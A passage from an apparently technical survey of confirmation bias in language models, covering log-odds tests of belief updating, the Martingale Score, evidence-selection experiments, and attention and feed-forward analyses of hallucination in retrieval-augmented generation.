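$$\ln(\text{odds after}) = \ln(\text{odds before}) + \ln LR$$

A passage with a likelihood ratio of 3 should add 1.1 to the log-odds, whatever the model believed before. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) expresses updates in log-odds for the same reason. To test for confirmation bias, a researcher would show the model each passage separately, record its probabilities before and after, and check whether equally strong passages shift the log-odds more when they agree with the model's prior belief.

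Measuring changes in belief in percentage points would be misleading. If an unbiased reader starts at 80% confidence, their confidence rises 12 points after the supporting passage and falls 23 points after the opposing one, even though the two passages are equally strong. The reader would seem to prefer contrary evidence.

Asking a model for its prior can also change the result. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and a Claude model gave substantially different probabilities depending on whether they estimated likelihoods before or after stating their priors and posteriors. Collecting the prior in a separate conversation would be safer.

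### Sources that contradict what the reader knows

A web page that contradicts something well established deserves less trust. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, two economists, work out what this implies for a reader who follows Bayes' rule but doubts the source. For an answer $A$ and a rival $B$, the likelihood ratio of a statement $s$ becomes

$$LR = \frac{\tau\,\sigma(s \mid A) + (1-\tau)\,\rho(s \mid A)}{\tau\,\sigma(s \mid B) + (1-\tau)\,\rho(s \mid B)}$$

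Here $\sigma$ is the probability of the statement if the source works as described, $\rho$ is the probability if the source works in some other way, and $\tau$ is the reader's trust in the description.

Suppose a source is supposed to be right 90% of the time, but the reader thinks there is an even chance that it is only guessing. The reader should treat it as right 70% of the time, so its statement multiplies the odds of a claim by 7/3 if it supports the claim and by 3/7 if it denies it. A reader who starts at 80% goes up to 90% if the source agrees and down to 63% if it disagrees. The probability that the source is reliable also changes, rising from 50% to 60% after agreement and falling to 34% after disagreement. It is then reasonable to give more weight to the next claim from a source that agreed, but this could look like confirmation bias in an experiment where one document makes several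 claims. On the original claim, agreement and disagreement shift the log-odds by the same amount, so the test described above would correctly find no bias.

Doubting a source can also push beliefs further the way they already lean. If the source in the example really is right 90% of the time and the reader's 80% belief is accurate, agreeing statements arrive more often than the reader expects, and the reader's belief rises on average from 80% to 83%. Noor and Yang call this confirmatory updating, and it can happen even if the reader doesn't treat agreeing evidence differently.

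Such doubt can't explain every form of confirmation bias. In an experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), people with opposite views on whether capital punishment deters crime read the same mixed evidence, and both groups became more convinced of their original views. Noor and Yang prove that doubt about a source can produce this pattern only if the reader's idea of what an untrustworthy source would say depends on the reader's opinion. Ordinary doubt would weaken both passages in the worked example equally and leave the odds at 4 to 1.

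### The Martingale Score

Someone who expects to be more confident tomorrow should be more confident today. A Bayesian's belief may rise or fall when new evidence arrives, but on average the expected change is zero. Mathematicians call this the martingale property. If $b$ is the initial belief and $\Delta b$ is the change, then

$$E[\Delta b \mid b = p] = 0 \quad \text{for every } p$$

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this into a test that needs no correct answers. They fit a straight line through the changes in belief over many questions:

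$$\Delta b = \beta_0 + \beta_1 b + \varepsilon$$

The slope $\beta_1$ is the Martingale Score. A score of 0.1 means a belief starting at 0.9 changes by 0.04 more, on average, than one starting at 0.5. A positive score means high beliefs tend to rise relative to low ones, which the researchers call belief entrenchment.

They tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Llama 4 Scout and Maverick. The models forecast events, judged contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and decided whether a conference should accept a research paper. Each model was tested in two ways, reasoning step by step (chain of thought) and debating a copy of itself. GPT-4o read the reasoning and rated the belief expressed at each step from 0 to 1. Its ratings correlated at 0.72 to 0.88 with those of two human raters and three other models.

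The score was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, subject and instructions that used step-by-step reasoning. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for paper reviews and 0.103 for contested opinions. These figures are per reasoning step, so the effect could build up over a long answer. Telling models to think critically barely changed the overall average, which was 0.072 with that instruction and 0.075 with none. In debates about forecasts, however, only 6 of 18 scores were positive, and none differed significantly from zero. Arguing both sides may have helped, although debate did not remove the pattern in the other two subjects.

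Combinations with scores further from zero also produced less accurate forecasts. With step-by-step reasoning, forecasts were slightly better than always answering 50% at a score of 0 and slightly worse at a score of 0.04. Across the tests with known outcomes, the link remained after He and colleagues adjusted for model, subject, instructions and method. It is still a correlation across combinations, and they acknowledge that they did not demonstrate it for paper reviews.

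A positive score can also arise without biased reasoning. The martingale property holds on average only if the initial beliefs are well calibrated. If events that a model rates at 60% happen 80% of the time, and those it rates at 40% happen 20% of the time, good evidence will push beliefs further in the direction they already lean. The researchers' method of measuring beliefs might also produce a positive score, because they treated the start of a reply as the prior, but a model may open cautiously and state a settled view only later. Random error in the ratings lowers the score, because an initial rating that is too high makes the next change look like a fall.

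This study covers only how models' beliefs change during their own reasoning. The paper-review prompts included an abstract and reviewers' comments, but the researchers did not vary them to see how models treated evidence that supported or contradicted their prior beliefs.

### Confirmation bias in chain-of-thought reasoning

Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, also studied reasoning that models generate themselves. They split the process into two stages, writing the reasoning and then choosing an answer from it. They tested three small models (Mistral-7B, Llama3-8B and OLMo2-7B) on multiple-choice questions. They treated the probabilities a model gave the options before reasoning as its initial belief, and measured the strength of that belief by entropy, which is low when one option has most of the probability.

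The detailed analysis used Mistral-7B on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions. When the model started with a strong belief, it wrote shorter reasoning, gave fewer reasons for rejecting the other options and more often argued for its original answer. Step-by-step reasoning lowered its accuracy from 71.1% to 69.0% and rarely corrected confident wrong answers. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, reasoning raised its accuracy from 21.7% to 34.3%.

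One-sided reasoning is consistent with confirmation bias, but a model could also write less about questions it finds easy. More direct evidence comes from an experiment in which one model (the reader) was given another's reasoning, which is similar to giving it a passage. The researchers selected cases where the reasoning contradicted the reader's initial answer and contained enough information to justify its conclusion. The table shows the percentage of these cases in which the reader adopted that conclusion. SocialIQA is a set of questions about social situations.

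| Reader | Questions | Strong initial belief | Medium | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | CommonsenseQA | 50.0 | 63.6 | 77.6 |
| Mistral-7B | CommonsenseQA | 51.0 | 71.8 | 83.3 |
| OLMo2-7B | SocialIQA | 41.7 | 42.5 | 56.5 |
| Mistral-7B | SocialIQA | 38.0 | 56.7 | 69.8 |

An unbiased reader would show the same trend, although Wan and colleagues take this resistance as a sign of confirmation bias. For example, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 is enough to overturn a belief held at 2 to 1 but too weak to overturn one held at 4 to 1. The researchers had access to the models' probabilities, so they could have checked whether the reasoning shifted the log-odds less when the belief was strong, but the table shows only the final choices.

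### Choosing which evidence to collect

A model can also reinforce a belief by looking only for evidence likely to agree with it. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapts a test that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. The model sees three numbers that satisfy a hidden rule. In each of up to 45 rounds, it guesses the rule and proposes three more numbers, and a program reports whether they fit. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6 and guesses "even numbers going up by two" could keep trying sets like 8, 10, 12 without learning that the rule is "any increasing numbers". Trying 1, 2, 3, which breaks the guessed rule, would reveal the mistake.

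The researchers tested eleven model configurations, six of which reasoned at length before answering. With the basic instructions, every configuration proposed more tests that fitted its guess than tests that did not fit it. The ratio of non-fitting to fitting tests ranged from 0.14 for Qwen3-32B with reasoning to 0.72 for Qwen3-14B without it. Configurations with higher ratios generally found the rule more often.

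Among the six models that reasoned first, average success rose from 42% to 56% when the instructions encouraged them to consider opposites or track two complementary rules. The other five averaged 19%, and asking them to track two rules lowered this to 13%. Reasoning itself did not make models more willing to test against their guess. Turning it on in Qwen3-32B raised success from 33% to 41% but lowered the ratio from 0.50 to 0.14.

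Testing cases that fit a guess isn't always a bias. As Klayman and Ha argued in 1987, such a test can disprove a guess that is broader than the true rule. Jhaveri and colleagues accept this but note that most of their hidden rules were broad, which makes it more useful to test cases that don't fit the guess.

The models in this experiment were given no passages, and they based their guesses on the numbers rather than on facts learned in training. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how models weigh a document they are given. It is more relevant to systems that write their own search queries, such as the agents that Xiao and Yu tested.

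### Supplied evidence of varying quality

Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, did supply passages. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o questions about science, trivia and arithmetic, with several kinds of evidence, and recorded each model's accuracy and stated confidence. For "conflicting" evidence, they replaced every sentence of a good passage with one that contradicted it. For "mixed" evidence (the paper calls this "contradictory"), they kept the good passage and added contradictions of half its sentences. The table gives the results for the science questions, in percent.

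| Evidence | GPT-3.5 confidence | GPT-3.5 accuracy | GPT-4o confidence | GPT-4o accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1 | 67.0 | 92.5 | 73.0 |
| Good | 94.3 | 84.1 | 98.6 | 91.5 |
| Conflicting | 82.7 | 57.2 | 87.5 | 67.5 |
| Mixed | 94.5 | 84.7 | 97.7 | 90.5 |
| Irrelevant | 71.4 | 53.0 | 86.1 | 70.0 |

Irrelevant text lowered both confidence and accuracy, although it should leave a belief unchanged. The effect was smaller when the text came from a completely different field. Both models were about as confident with mixed evidence as with good evidence, when the contradictions should have made the models less sure. Even adding as many contradictions as there were good sentences made little difference.

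Kim and colleagues suggest that models favour text that agrees with their parametric knowledge, but this only partly explains the accuracy figures. GPT-3.5 answered 67% of the science questions correctly without evidence and 84.7% with mixed evidence, so on at least 17.7% of the questions it switched from a wrong answer to the correct one, following text that contradicted its original answer. The models may have favoured the correct sentences because these were more coherent than the contradictions, or because the models could recognise correct statements that they could not recall unaided.

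In their experiment, confidence in wrong answers also grew without text that matched the model's beliefs. For arithmetic problems, the conflicting evidence was a faulty worked solution. It raised GPT-3.5's stated confidence from 74% to 93%, while accuracy fell from 7.8% to 2.3%.

### Updates that confirm or overturn an answer

Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026), in *DERELAB*, directly compared agreeing and contrary evidence. They asked models whether a conclusion followed from invented rules about things with made-up names, so that the models could not rely on facts from training. They then supplied new facts one at a time, each of which either supported the model's current answer or introduced an exception that overturned it.

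The study tested nine models, one of them both with and without extended reasoning, on two kinds of problem. In 17 of 19 comparisons, accuracy was significantly higher after facts that supported the conclusion than after facts that overturned it. GPT-5.1 had the largest gap, 94 points, on problems with general rules and exceptions, where it handled only 3.5% of the overturning facts correctly. Its gap was 25 points on problems about categories that inherit properties. GPT-5-mini recognised 95.4% of the overturning facts as weakening the conclusion but gave the right answer after only 20.3% of them.

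A model could show these gaps without giving supporting facts extra weight, because the right response to a supporting fact was to repeat the previous answer, while an overturning fact required a change. A model that always repeated its last answer would score 100% after supporting facts and 0% after overturning ones. On the rule-and-exception problems, extended reasoning reduced Qwen3-32B's gap from 67 points to less than 1. That suggests the model had the information it needed but failed to work out the new conclusion when it answered immediately.

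### How much evidence a belief absorbs

Two beliefs with the same probability can differ in how easily they change. Someone who has seen one head in two coin tosses and someone who has seen twenty in forty should both predict heads with probability 0.5. One more head should raise the first prediction to 0.6 but the second only to 0.51. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured this resistance to change in nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters. They gave the models evidence about a coin, either as a list of tosses or as a summary of the counts, then added the same new tosses in both cases.

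They fitted the model's later prediction to the old proportion of heads, $\pi$, and the proportion in $m$ new tosses, $\kappa$:

$$p_{\text{after}} = c + a\pi + S\kappa, \qquad w = m\,\frac{a}{S}$$

The weight $w$ is the number of new tosses that would count as much as the old belief. For an ideal observer who has seen 64 tosses, the weight is 64, whether the tosses were presented as a list or a summary. In the nine models, the weight ranged from 20 to 53 for a list of 64 tosses and from 9 to 151 for a summary, depending on the model and the wording of the question. Larger models were no closer to 64. When three of the models reasoned first and wrote down the counts, the weight was 58 to 67 for both lists and summaries.

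Comparing passages that agree with a model's beliefs to passages that contradict them could mislead if one is a detailed account and the other a short summary, because the model might weight them differently based on their form. Matching two beliefs by their current probability isn't enough either, since one may be much easier to change. Li and colleagues did not test beliefs learned in training, for which the prompt has no list of evidence for the model to reread.

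*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) applied the log-odds measure to more realistic evidence. The researchers built 96,000 hypotheses about drugs, genes and traits from published data. A model read summaries of related experiments and, after each one, stated the probability that the hypothesis was true. The change in log-odds measured how much weight the model gave that summary. The researchers compared this weight with how often hypotheses turned out to be supported after updates of that size.

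Every model updated more than the outcomes justified. Qwen3-30B without reasoning updated about eight times as much as it should have, while Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overreacted less. Overreaction is the opposite of stubbornness, but it isn't confirmation bias, because if a model exaggerates supporting and opposing evidence equally, a balanced pair still cancels out and leaves the odds at 4 to 1.

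The joint effect of a matched supporting and opposing summary should equal the sum of their separate effects, but in practice it did not. In Qwen3-30B without reasoning, the two differed by a factor of about 5.7 in the odds. Training the model to state accurate probabilities reduced this factor to less than 1.3. A preference that appears only when a model sees two passages together may therefore come from how it combines evidence, even if it treats each passage fairly on its own.

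The order of evidence can have a similar effect, and training can reduce it. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (2026) found that models trained to imitate a Bayesian assistant gave equally good recommendations when the researchers shuffled the evidence.

The study closest to the test described earlier comes from medicine. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) compared how models revised a patient's risk of needing ventilation after signs of worsening and matched signs of improvement. When the evidence was strong, worsening caused the larger proportional revision in 66.8% of cases and improvement in 27.5%. The models favoured signs of worsening in all four bands of prior risk, and most strongly in the lowest, even after an adjustment for how much room each estimate had to move. This is a bias towards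 bad news rather than confirmation bias, which would have made the models favour signs of improvement when they already thought the risk was low.

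## Observational studies: attention and internal activity when models hallucinate

In this section, matching text means any text that names the parametric answer. To find out whether it receives more attention, researchers have to record what happens inside a model while it answers. Most studies that have done this compared hallucinated answers with good ones, rather than text that agrees with the model's beliefs with text that contradicts them, so they provide only indirect evidence about the hypothesis.

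### What attention weights leave out

A large attention weight on a small value vector adds little to a head's output. Suppose a head gives "Beyoncé" a weight of 0.8 and "Coldplay" 0.2, and their value vectors have lengths of 0.5 and 5. "Beyoncé" then contributes a vector of length 0.4 and "Coldplay" one of length 1, although "Beyoncé" has four times the weight. The vector's direction matters too, since copy-suppression heads attend to a name and make the model less likely to output it.

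Some tokens, called attention sinks, attract attention whatever they mean. The usual example is the first token of the prompt. In *FACTUM*, Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026) measured attention to this token while two Llama models wrote reports with citations. The models gave it more attention when their citations were correct than when they were incorrect. More attention to the sink leaves less for the documents, so low attention to the documents does not always mean the model is neglecting them.

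Averaging attention over all heads can hide the heads that matter. *Counting on Thinking* (2026) tested how four models add up evidence from letters. In the five layers recorded, 15 to 17 heads per model accounted for about 90% of the attention to the letters, so an average over all heads would mostly reflect other functions.

Taking the maximum over heads has the opposite weakness, because a single head can make a token look important. *That's Deprecated!* (2025) includes such maps for a Llama model given a false statement about a country's capital. Attention to the false capital grew in the deeper layers, and the researchers concluded that the model was relying on the context. But these maps can't show whether the true capital would have received more attention in the same place.

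Attention can still predict failure. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) reports 126,473 trials in which small models had to find a piece of evidence in a longer text. Depending on the model, attention to the evidence explained 35 to 58% of the variation in loss, a measure of error. Text length explained only 2 to 8%, which suggests that softmax crowding matters less than competition from conflicting text. When nothing in the text conflicted with the evidence, attention explained only 2 to 10%. Qwen2.5-1.5B could lose about half of its attention to the evidence before its performance suddenly dropped, so a moderate difference in attention may not affect the answer.

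### Comparing answers with and without a passage

Researchers can also measure a passage's influence by removing it. Bouke (2026), in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, had a model compute the probability of each sentence in an existing answer, first with the documents and then without them. For a sentence $y$ of $|y|$ tokens and a context $c$, the difference is

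$$\text{gap}(y) = \frac{1}{|y|} \sum_t \big[\ln p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, c) - \ln p(y_t \mid y_{<t})\big]$$

A sentence that draws on the documents should become much less probable without them. An unsupported sentence should change little.

Bouke tested this on RAGTruth, a collection of answers in which people marked the statements that the supplied documents did not support. The usual score for such a detector is the AUC, the probability that it rates a random hallucination as more suspicious than a random supported statement. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. With Qwen2.5-14B computing the probabilities, the gap achieved an AUC of 0.745 on RAGTruth but only 0.603 on RAGBench, a collection of short answers. Bouke argues that the RAGBench score is lower because a model can often produce short answers from memory, so removing the documents makes little difference.

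This is a serious limitation for studying text that matches the model's beliefs. Suppose a passage multiplies the odds of the answer it supports by 19. If that answer started at a probability of 5%, it rises to 50%, and the gap is 2.3. If it was the model's own answer and started at 90%, it rises to 99.4%, and the gap is only 0.1. The passage shifts the log-odds by the same amount in both cases, but it seems to have almost no influence when it agrees with the model.

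Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, removed one sentence of the context at a time and measured how far the model's next-token probabilities changed. Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ with their average, $M$:

$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_i P_i \ln \frac{P_i}{M_i} + \frac{1}{2} \sum_i Q_i \ln \frac{Q_i}{M_i}$$

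The divergence is 0 if the distributions are identical. If they do not overlap, $M_i$ is half of whichever probability is not zero, so every logarithm equals $\ln 2$ and the divergence reaches its maximum of 0.693.

On three question sets and four models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, the sentence with the highest divergence usually matched the human-marked evidence better than the sentences that earlier methods chose. The average improvement was about 10.7%. Li, Chen and colleagues conclude that when every sentence has a low score, the model answered from memory or the passages were irrelevant. But a passage that merely confirmed the model's answer could also produce low scores.

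They then applied the measure to individual heads and feed-forward layers. The heads whose output depended most on the key sentence were mainly in the upper layers. Feed-forward layers in the middle and upper parts of the models also depended on it, so feed-forward activity isn't a pure measure of memory.

One of their checks is hard to interpret because they report rank correlations of 6.65 to 8.06 between two ways of ranking the layers, and a correlation can't exceed 1. The figures may be ten times the real values. An experiment on Qwen2-1.5B provides better support, because disabling components with higher scores caused larger drops in attribution accuracy.

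### The claim of "attention locking"

*Shadows in the Attention* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) claims that models enter a state in which their attention settles into a new pattern and their errors become hard to correct. The study used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, and six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Falcon and Qwen families. GPT-4o wrote two series of snippets for each question, one relevant and one irrelevant. The relevant series was mostly accurate, with a few plausible errors. The paper describes the irrelevant series as misleading content in one place and as unrelated facts in another.

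Wei and colleagues added one snippet per round for 15 rounds. After each round, they compared the model's attention weights and final-layer vector with those from the question alone. Within about five to eight rounds, the divergence between the two sets of attention weights levelled off near 0.69, and the correlation between their rankings approached zero. They call this point the attention-locking threshold.

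However, the Jensen–Shannon divergence has a maximum of 0.693, and the final values were 0.691 to 0.692. The divergence was already 0.674 to 0.679 after the first snippet, so it had almost no room to rise and was bound to level off.

The length of the prompts could explain these values. A prompt with snippets has more tokens than the question alone, so the researchers padded the shorter list of weights with numbers close to zero. Added tokens then count as a change in attention even if the model has no preference among them. For example, suppose a model always spreads its attention evenly, so it never locks onto any part of the text. If its prompt grows from 10 tokens to 1,000, the divergence is 0.665. If it grows to 10,000, the divergence is 0.689.

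The rank correlations suggest the same problem. In every published round, the two Qwen models have the same correlations as each other to four decimal places, as do the two Llama models. Models with different weights are unlikely to change their rankings by exactly the same amount. Models in the same family divide text into tokens in the same way, so their prompts have the same lengths and padding would affect them equally. Wei and colleagues also report that the entropy of attention rose, meaning that attention became more spread out. For evenly spread attention, entropy is the logarithm of the number of tokens, so it also rises as a prompt gets longer.

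The hallucination rates have problems of their own. An answer counted as a hallucination if any one of three detectors flagged it:

- The answer had a similarity score below 0.7 when compared with a reference answer.
- It contained a name, number or other factual detail that was missing from the references.
- It did not follow logically from any reference.

A correct answer with one extra detail could therefore count as a hallucination. After the first snippet, hallucination rates were 78 to 90% with relevant text and 88 to 96% with irrelevant text. By round 15, they had reached 90 to 92% with relevant text and 100% with irrelevant text. Every published rate is a multiple of 2%, which suggests that each came from 50 answers rather than 817, and that a difference of two percentage points is one answer.

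From round 7 onwards, all six models had the same average similarity to the reference answers, 0.8228 with relevant text and 0.8119 with irrelevant text. Six models writing their own answers should not produce identical averages. The scoring program may have included the added snippets as part of the answer and cut the text off at a fixed length, so it scored the same snippets every time. This would also explain why two measures of word overlap with the references fell steadily as the prompts grew. All ten published figures for Qwen2.5-1.5B in rounds 7 and 15 also match those for Llama3-8B, which looks like a copying error.

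Wei and colleagues describe "high-confidence" hallucinations but did not measure confidence. They also report a correlation of −0.66 between locking and how easily errors could be corrected, but do not describe how they tried to correct them. They did not record what each model believed beforehand or vary whether the snippets agreed with those beliefs, so even sound measurements could not show that attention favours matching text.

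### ReDeEP: losing the context and adding too much memory

*ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) gives a more carefully tested account of what happens inside a model when it hallucinates. It examines answers from RAGTruth for which the supplied documents were accurate, so a hallucination is a statement that those documents contradict or do not support. The main analysis uses Llama2-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads.

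They designed two scores. The external context score estimates how much of the attended text survives in the output. For each generated token, it takes the 10% of context tokens to which a head gives the most attention and averages their final-layer vectors, $x_j$. It then compares this average with the final-layer vector of the generated token, $x_n$, using the cosine of the angle between them:

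$$E = \cos\Big(\frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{j \in I} x_j,\; x_n\Big)$$

Here $I$ is the set of attended tokens. A high score means the output resembles the text the head attended to, so the score depends on more than the attention weights.

The parametric knowledge score measures how much each feed-forward layer changes the model's prediction. It converts the vector into next-token probabilities before and after the layer, $q_{\text{before}}$ and $q_{\text{after}}$, and calculates their divergence:

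$$P = \text{JSD}(q_{\text{before}},\, q_{\text{after}})$$

In 1,006 of the 1,024 heads, the external context score was higher on average for truthful answers than for hallucinated ones. Many of the heads most strongly linked to hallucination tend to copy tokens from the prompt. The parametric knowledge score was higher for hallucinations, particularly in later layers.

Sun, Zang and colleagues also checked whether the heads had attended to the wrong text. They split the documents into spans and found the one that received the most attention while Llama2-7B was hallucinating. In 77.5% of cases, GPT-4o judged that this span could be evidence of a conflict with the answer. The model had usually attended to the relevant text but failed to use it, which shows that attention weights alone can reveal little about the final answer. There is no equivalent figure for truthful answers, so it is unclear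 whether 77.5% is unusually low.

ReDeEP attributes hallucination to a model retaining too little of the supplied text and adding too much learned knowledge. Under the hypothesis, the model instead attends too much to text that agrees with what it already believes. Both could happen in the same answer, but ReDeEP's results could arise even if the documents contained no matching text.

They also compared hallucinations with truthful answers that Llama2-7B could give without documents, so the documents agreed with its existing knowledge. For these truthful answers, the copying heads had higher external context scores and the feed-forward layers added less. This might mean that models use text better when it matches their knowledge, but the two groups also differed in truthfulness. A fair test would compare truthful answers that the model could give without documents with truthful answers that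 it could give only with them.

To test for causes, the researchers replaced the attention scores of 32 copying heads with random noise while the model processed truthful answers. Separately, they multiplied the output of five feed-forward layers by ten. Both changes lowered the probability of the truthful answers more than the same changes to nearby heads or layers did. These components clearly matter, but a tenfold increase is so extreme that it is weak evidence about the ordinary variation between good and bad answers.

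### Detecting and correcting hallucinations

ReDeEP combines the two scores into a detector. For each token, it adds up the parametric knowledge scores of selected feed-forward layers, $F$, and subtracts the external context scores of selected heads, $A$:

$$H = \sum_{l \in F} \alpha P^{\,l} - \sum_{h \in A} \beta E^{\,h}$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive, so a high $H$ suggests hallucination. A second version compares longer stretches of text instead of single tokens. It reached AUCs of 0.73 to 0.82 on RAGTruth with three Llama models, and 0.74 to 0.84 on another collection, Dolly. On RAGTruth with Llama2-7B, it scored only slightly higher than the next-best method (0.746 versus 0.729).

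The correction method, AARF ("Add Attention Reduce FFN"), takes effect whenever $H$ exceeds a threshold. It multiplies the output of the copying heads by a number above 1 and the output of the selected feed-forward layers by a number between 0 and 1. GPT-4o rated the answers produced with AARF as having somewhat fewer hallucinations than those produced without it. AARF doesn't change the attention weights, so if a copying head were attending to a misleading mention of the parametric answer, AARF would amplify that mention too.

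*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) found a serious problem with the detection results. A detector can score well on RAGTruth by recognising the task, because hallucination rates differ between its three tasks. Llama2-7B hallucinated in 86% of its answers when turning structured data into prose, 52% when answering questions and 46% when summarising news. The table gives the AUC of ReDeEP's token-level version for all tasks together and for each task separately.

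| Model | All tasks | Data-to-text | Questions | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Llama2-13B | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.56 |

A trivial rule that labels every data-to-text answer a hallucination, and no other answer, had an AUC of 0.71 for Llama2-7B. ReDeEP also transferred poorly. With settings chosen on RAGTruth, its AUC on Dolly was 0.50 for Llama3-8B, no better than guessing.

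The mixture of tasks may also have affected the original comparison of heads. If turning data into prose produces low external context scores for a reason unrelated to hallucination, nearly every head would still show lower scores for hallucinations, because so many of them came from that task. Dubanowska and colleagues did not check this, but repeating the comparison within each task would settle it. For questions alone, the task most relevant to the hypothesis, the scores are slightly informative about hallucination.

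The scores may also not measure what their names suggest. *LUMINA* (2025) argues that researchers had shown that the scores correlate with hallucination but had not verified that they reflect the use of context and learned knowledge. Li, Chen and colleagues found that feed-forward layers also depend on the supplied text, which supports this concern. A feed-forward layer could change the prediction greatly because it is building on what an attention head has just copied.

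Dassen and colleagues found almost the opposite of ReDeEP's result in a related task. They defined a hallucinated citation as one that points to a document that doesn't support the statement. In Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, feed-forward activity was stronger for correct citations than for hallucinated ones. They suggest that the model was using stored knowledge to confirm the text in its context. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because Dassen and colleagues measured the length of the vector that each feed-forward layer added, while ReDeEP measured the change in predicted words. Dassen and colleagues also looked only at the token that named the source. But together the results show that strong feed-forward activity isn't a reliable sign of error.

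### How passages change a model's internal state

Yeh and Li (2026), in *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, studied larger and newer models: Gemma3-27B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-Next-80B. They recorded the vector at the last token of the prompt and compared its position when the prompt contained no document, a relevant document, a distracting one or a random one. Distracting documents resembled the question but did not support the answer, while random ones were retrieved for a different question.

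Random documents moved the final-layer vector furthest, and relevant ones generally moved it little. The size of the shift was closely linked to refusals. The next table shows, in percentages, how Gemma3-27B answered TriviaQA questions it could get right without any document. The base model is the version before it was trained to follow instructions.

| Document | Base: correct | Base: declined | Instruction-trained: correct | Instruction-trained: declined |
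|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 92.4 | 3.4 | 90.4 | 3.1 |
| Distracting | 79.5 | 4.7 | 8.5 | 61.8 |
| Random | 89.4 | 3.8 | 1.7 | 97.6 |

The base model rarely declined to answer, and random documents hardly moved its vector. Much of the shift in the instruction-trained model's vector therefore seems to reflect declining to answer. This fits the finding by Cheng and colleagues that irrelevant text stops models from giving answers they know, and it suggests that instruction training is largely responsible for that effect.

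Yeh and Li interpret the small shift in internal state from relevant documents as a sign that these documents mainly confirm what a model already knows. They believe this helps explain confirmation bias. They also conclude that relevant documents often fail to change the model's internal state enough on questions it couldn't answer alone.

The paper's accuracy figures make it difficult to interpret the small shifts this way. By definition, Gemma3-27B got none of the hard questions right without a document, but with a relevant one, the instruction-trained version answered 65.2% of the hard TriviaQA questions correctly. So in most cases, a small shift was enough to correct the answer. The plots reduce thousands of dimensions to the two with the most variation, and these may mainly separate answering from declining. Replacing one name with another could therefore make an answer correct while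 appearing as only a small shift on the plot.

The same caution applies to Yeh and Li's analysis of layers. In the later layers of Llama 4 Scout, the vectors for prompts with relevant documents moved towards those for prompts without documents, which they take as evidence that learned knowledge becomes dominant there. But the vectors could converge even if the model took its answer from the document, because in both cases it is about to give the same type of answer, and for easy questions usually the same answer.

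Yeh and Li also tested prompts that combined one relevant document with three others. The vectors stayed close to those for the relevant document alone, and accuracy often did not fall. But on hard PopQA questions, three distracting documents reduced Qwen3-Next-80B's accuracy from 81.0% to 57.1%, while three random ones raised it to 93.8%. Yeh and Li did not sort the distracting documents by whether they mentioned the model's own wrong answer, so it is unclear whether parametric bias caused any of that loss.

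### No direct test of attention to matching text

No known study has directly tested the second claim in the hypothesis, that models give more attention to text that matches their beliefs. A direct test would compare attention to the same passage when it matches the model's belief and when it doesn't, with relevance, position and length held fixed.

The design of *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing this question. The researchers gave GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B prompts such as "Redefine: The official language of Australia is Indonesian. The official language of Australia is". The models could complete all of these facts correctly without the false statement. In a second version, they put the true answer in the same place, so the text matched what the models knew.

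Campregher and colleagues also strengthened certain attention heads that usually make the models more likely to give the learned answer. When the prompt contained the false statement, multiplying the attention in these heads by ten raised GPT-2's correct answers from 412 to 5,274 out of 10,000. When the prompt contained the true statement, the same change lowered both models' accuracy to below 70%. These heads seem to make a model less likely to repeat what the prompt states, whether or not the model believes it. But they didn't record how much attention the true and false words received before the change.

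*Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) compares a model's attention weights when its stored notes about a user are neutral and when they are biased towards a particular choice. With biased notes, the model attended more to the notes and less to the user's request. In one layer, it gave markedly more attention to biased notes that shared words with the biased choice, or with the setting it affected, than to other biased notes. The researchers did not test whether the bias in the notes matched anything the model had learned in training.

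The best indirect evidence for the claim is still the experiment by Kamath and colleagues, in which heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku attended to the answer option that the model recognised as correct. To extend it to retrieved passages, researchers could train two copies of one model to believe different invented facts, then give both copies a passage that matches one copy's belief and contradicts the other's. For each head, they could compare the attention weights on the disputed name and the size of the vectors that the head carries forward. Repeating this with many facts, and swapping which copy learns which version, would balance out other differences between the copies.

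## Intervention studies: changing attention and feed-forward layers

In this section, matching text means text that states the parametric answer. Recordings of a head attending to "Beyoncé" can't show whether the attention helped to produce that answer. Experimenters can test this by changing the head while keeping the prompt and the rest of the model the same. If "Beyoncé" then becomes less probable, the head was part of the cause.

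### How researchers intervene

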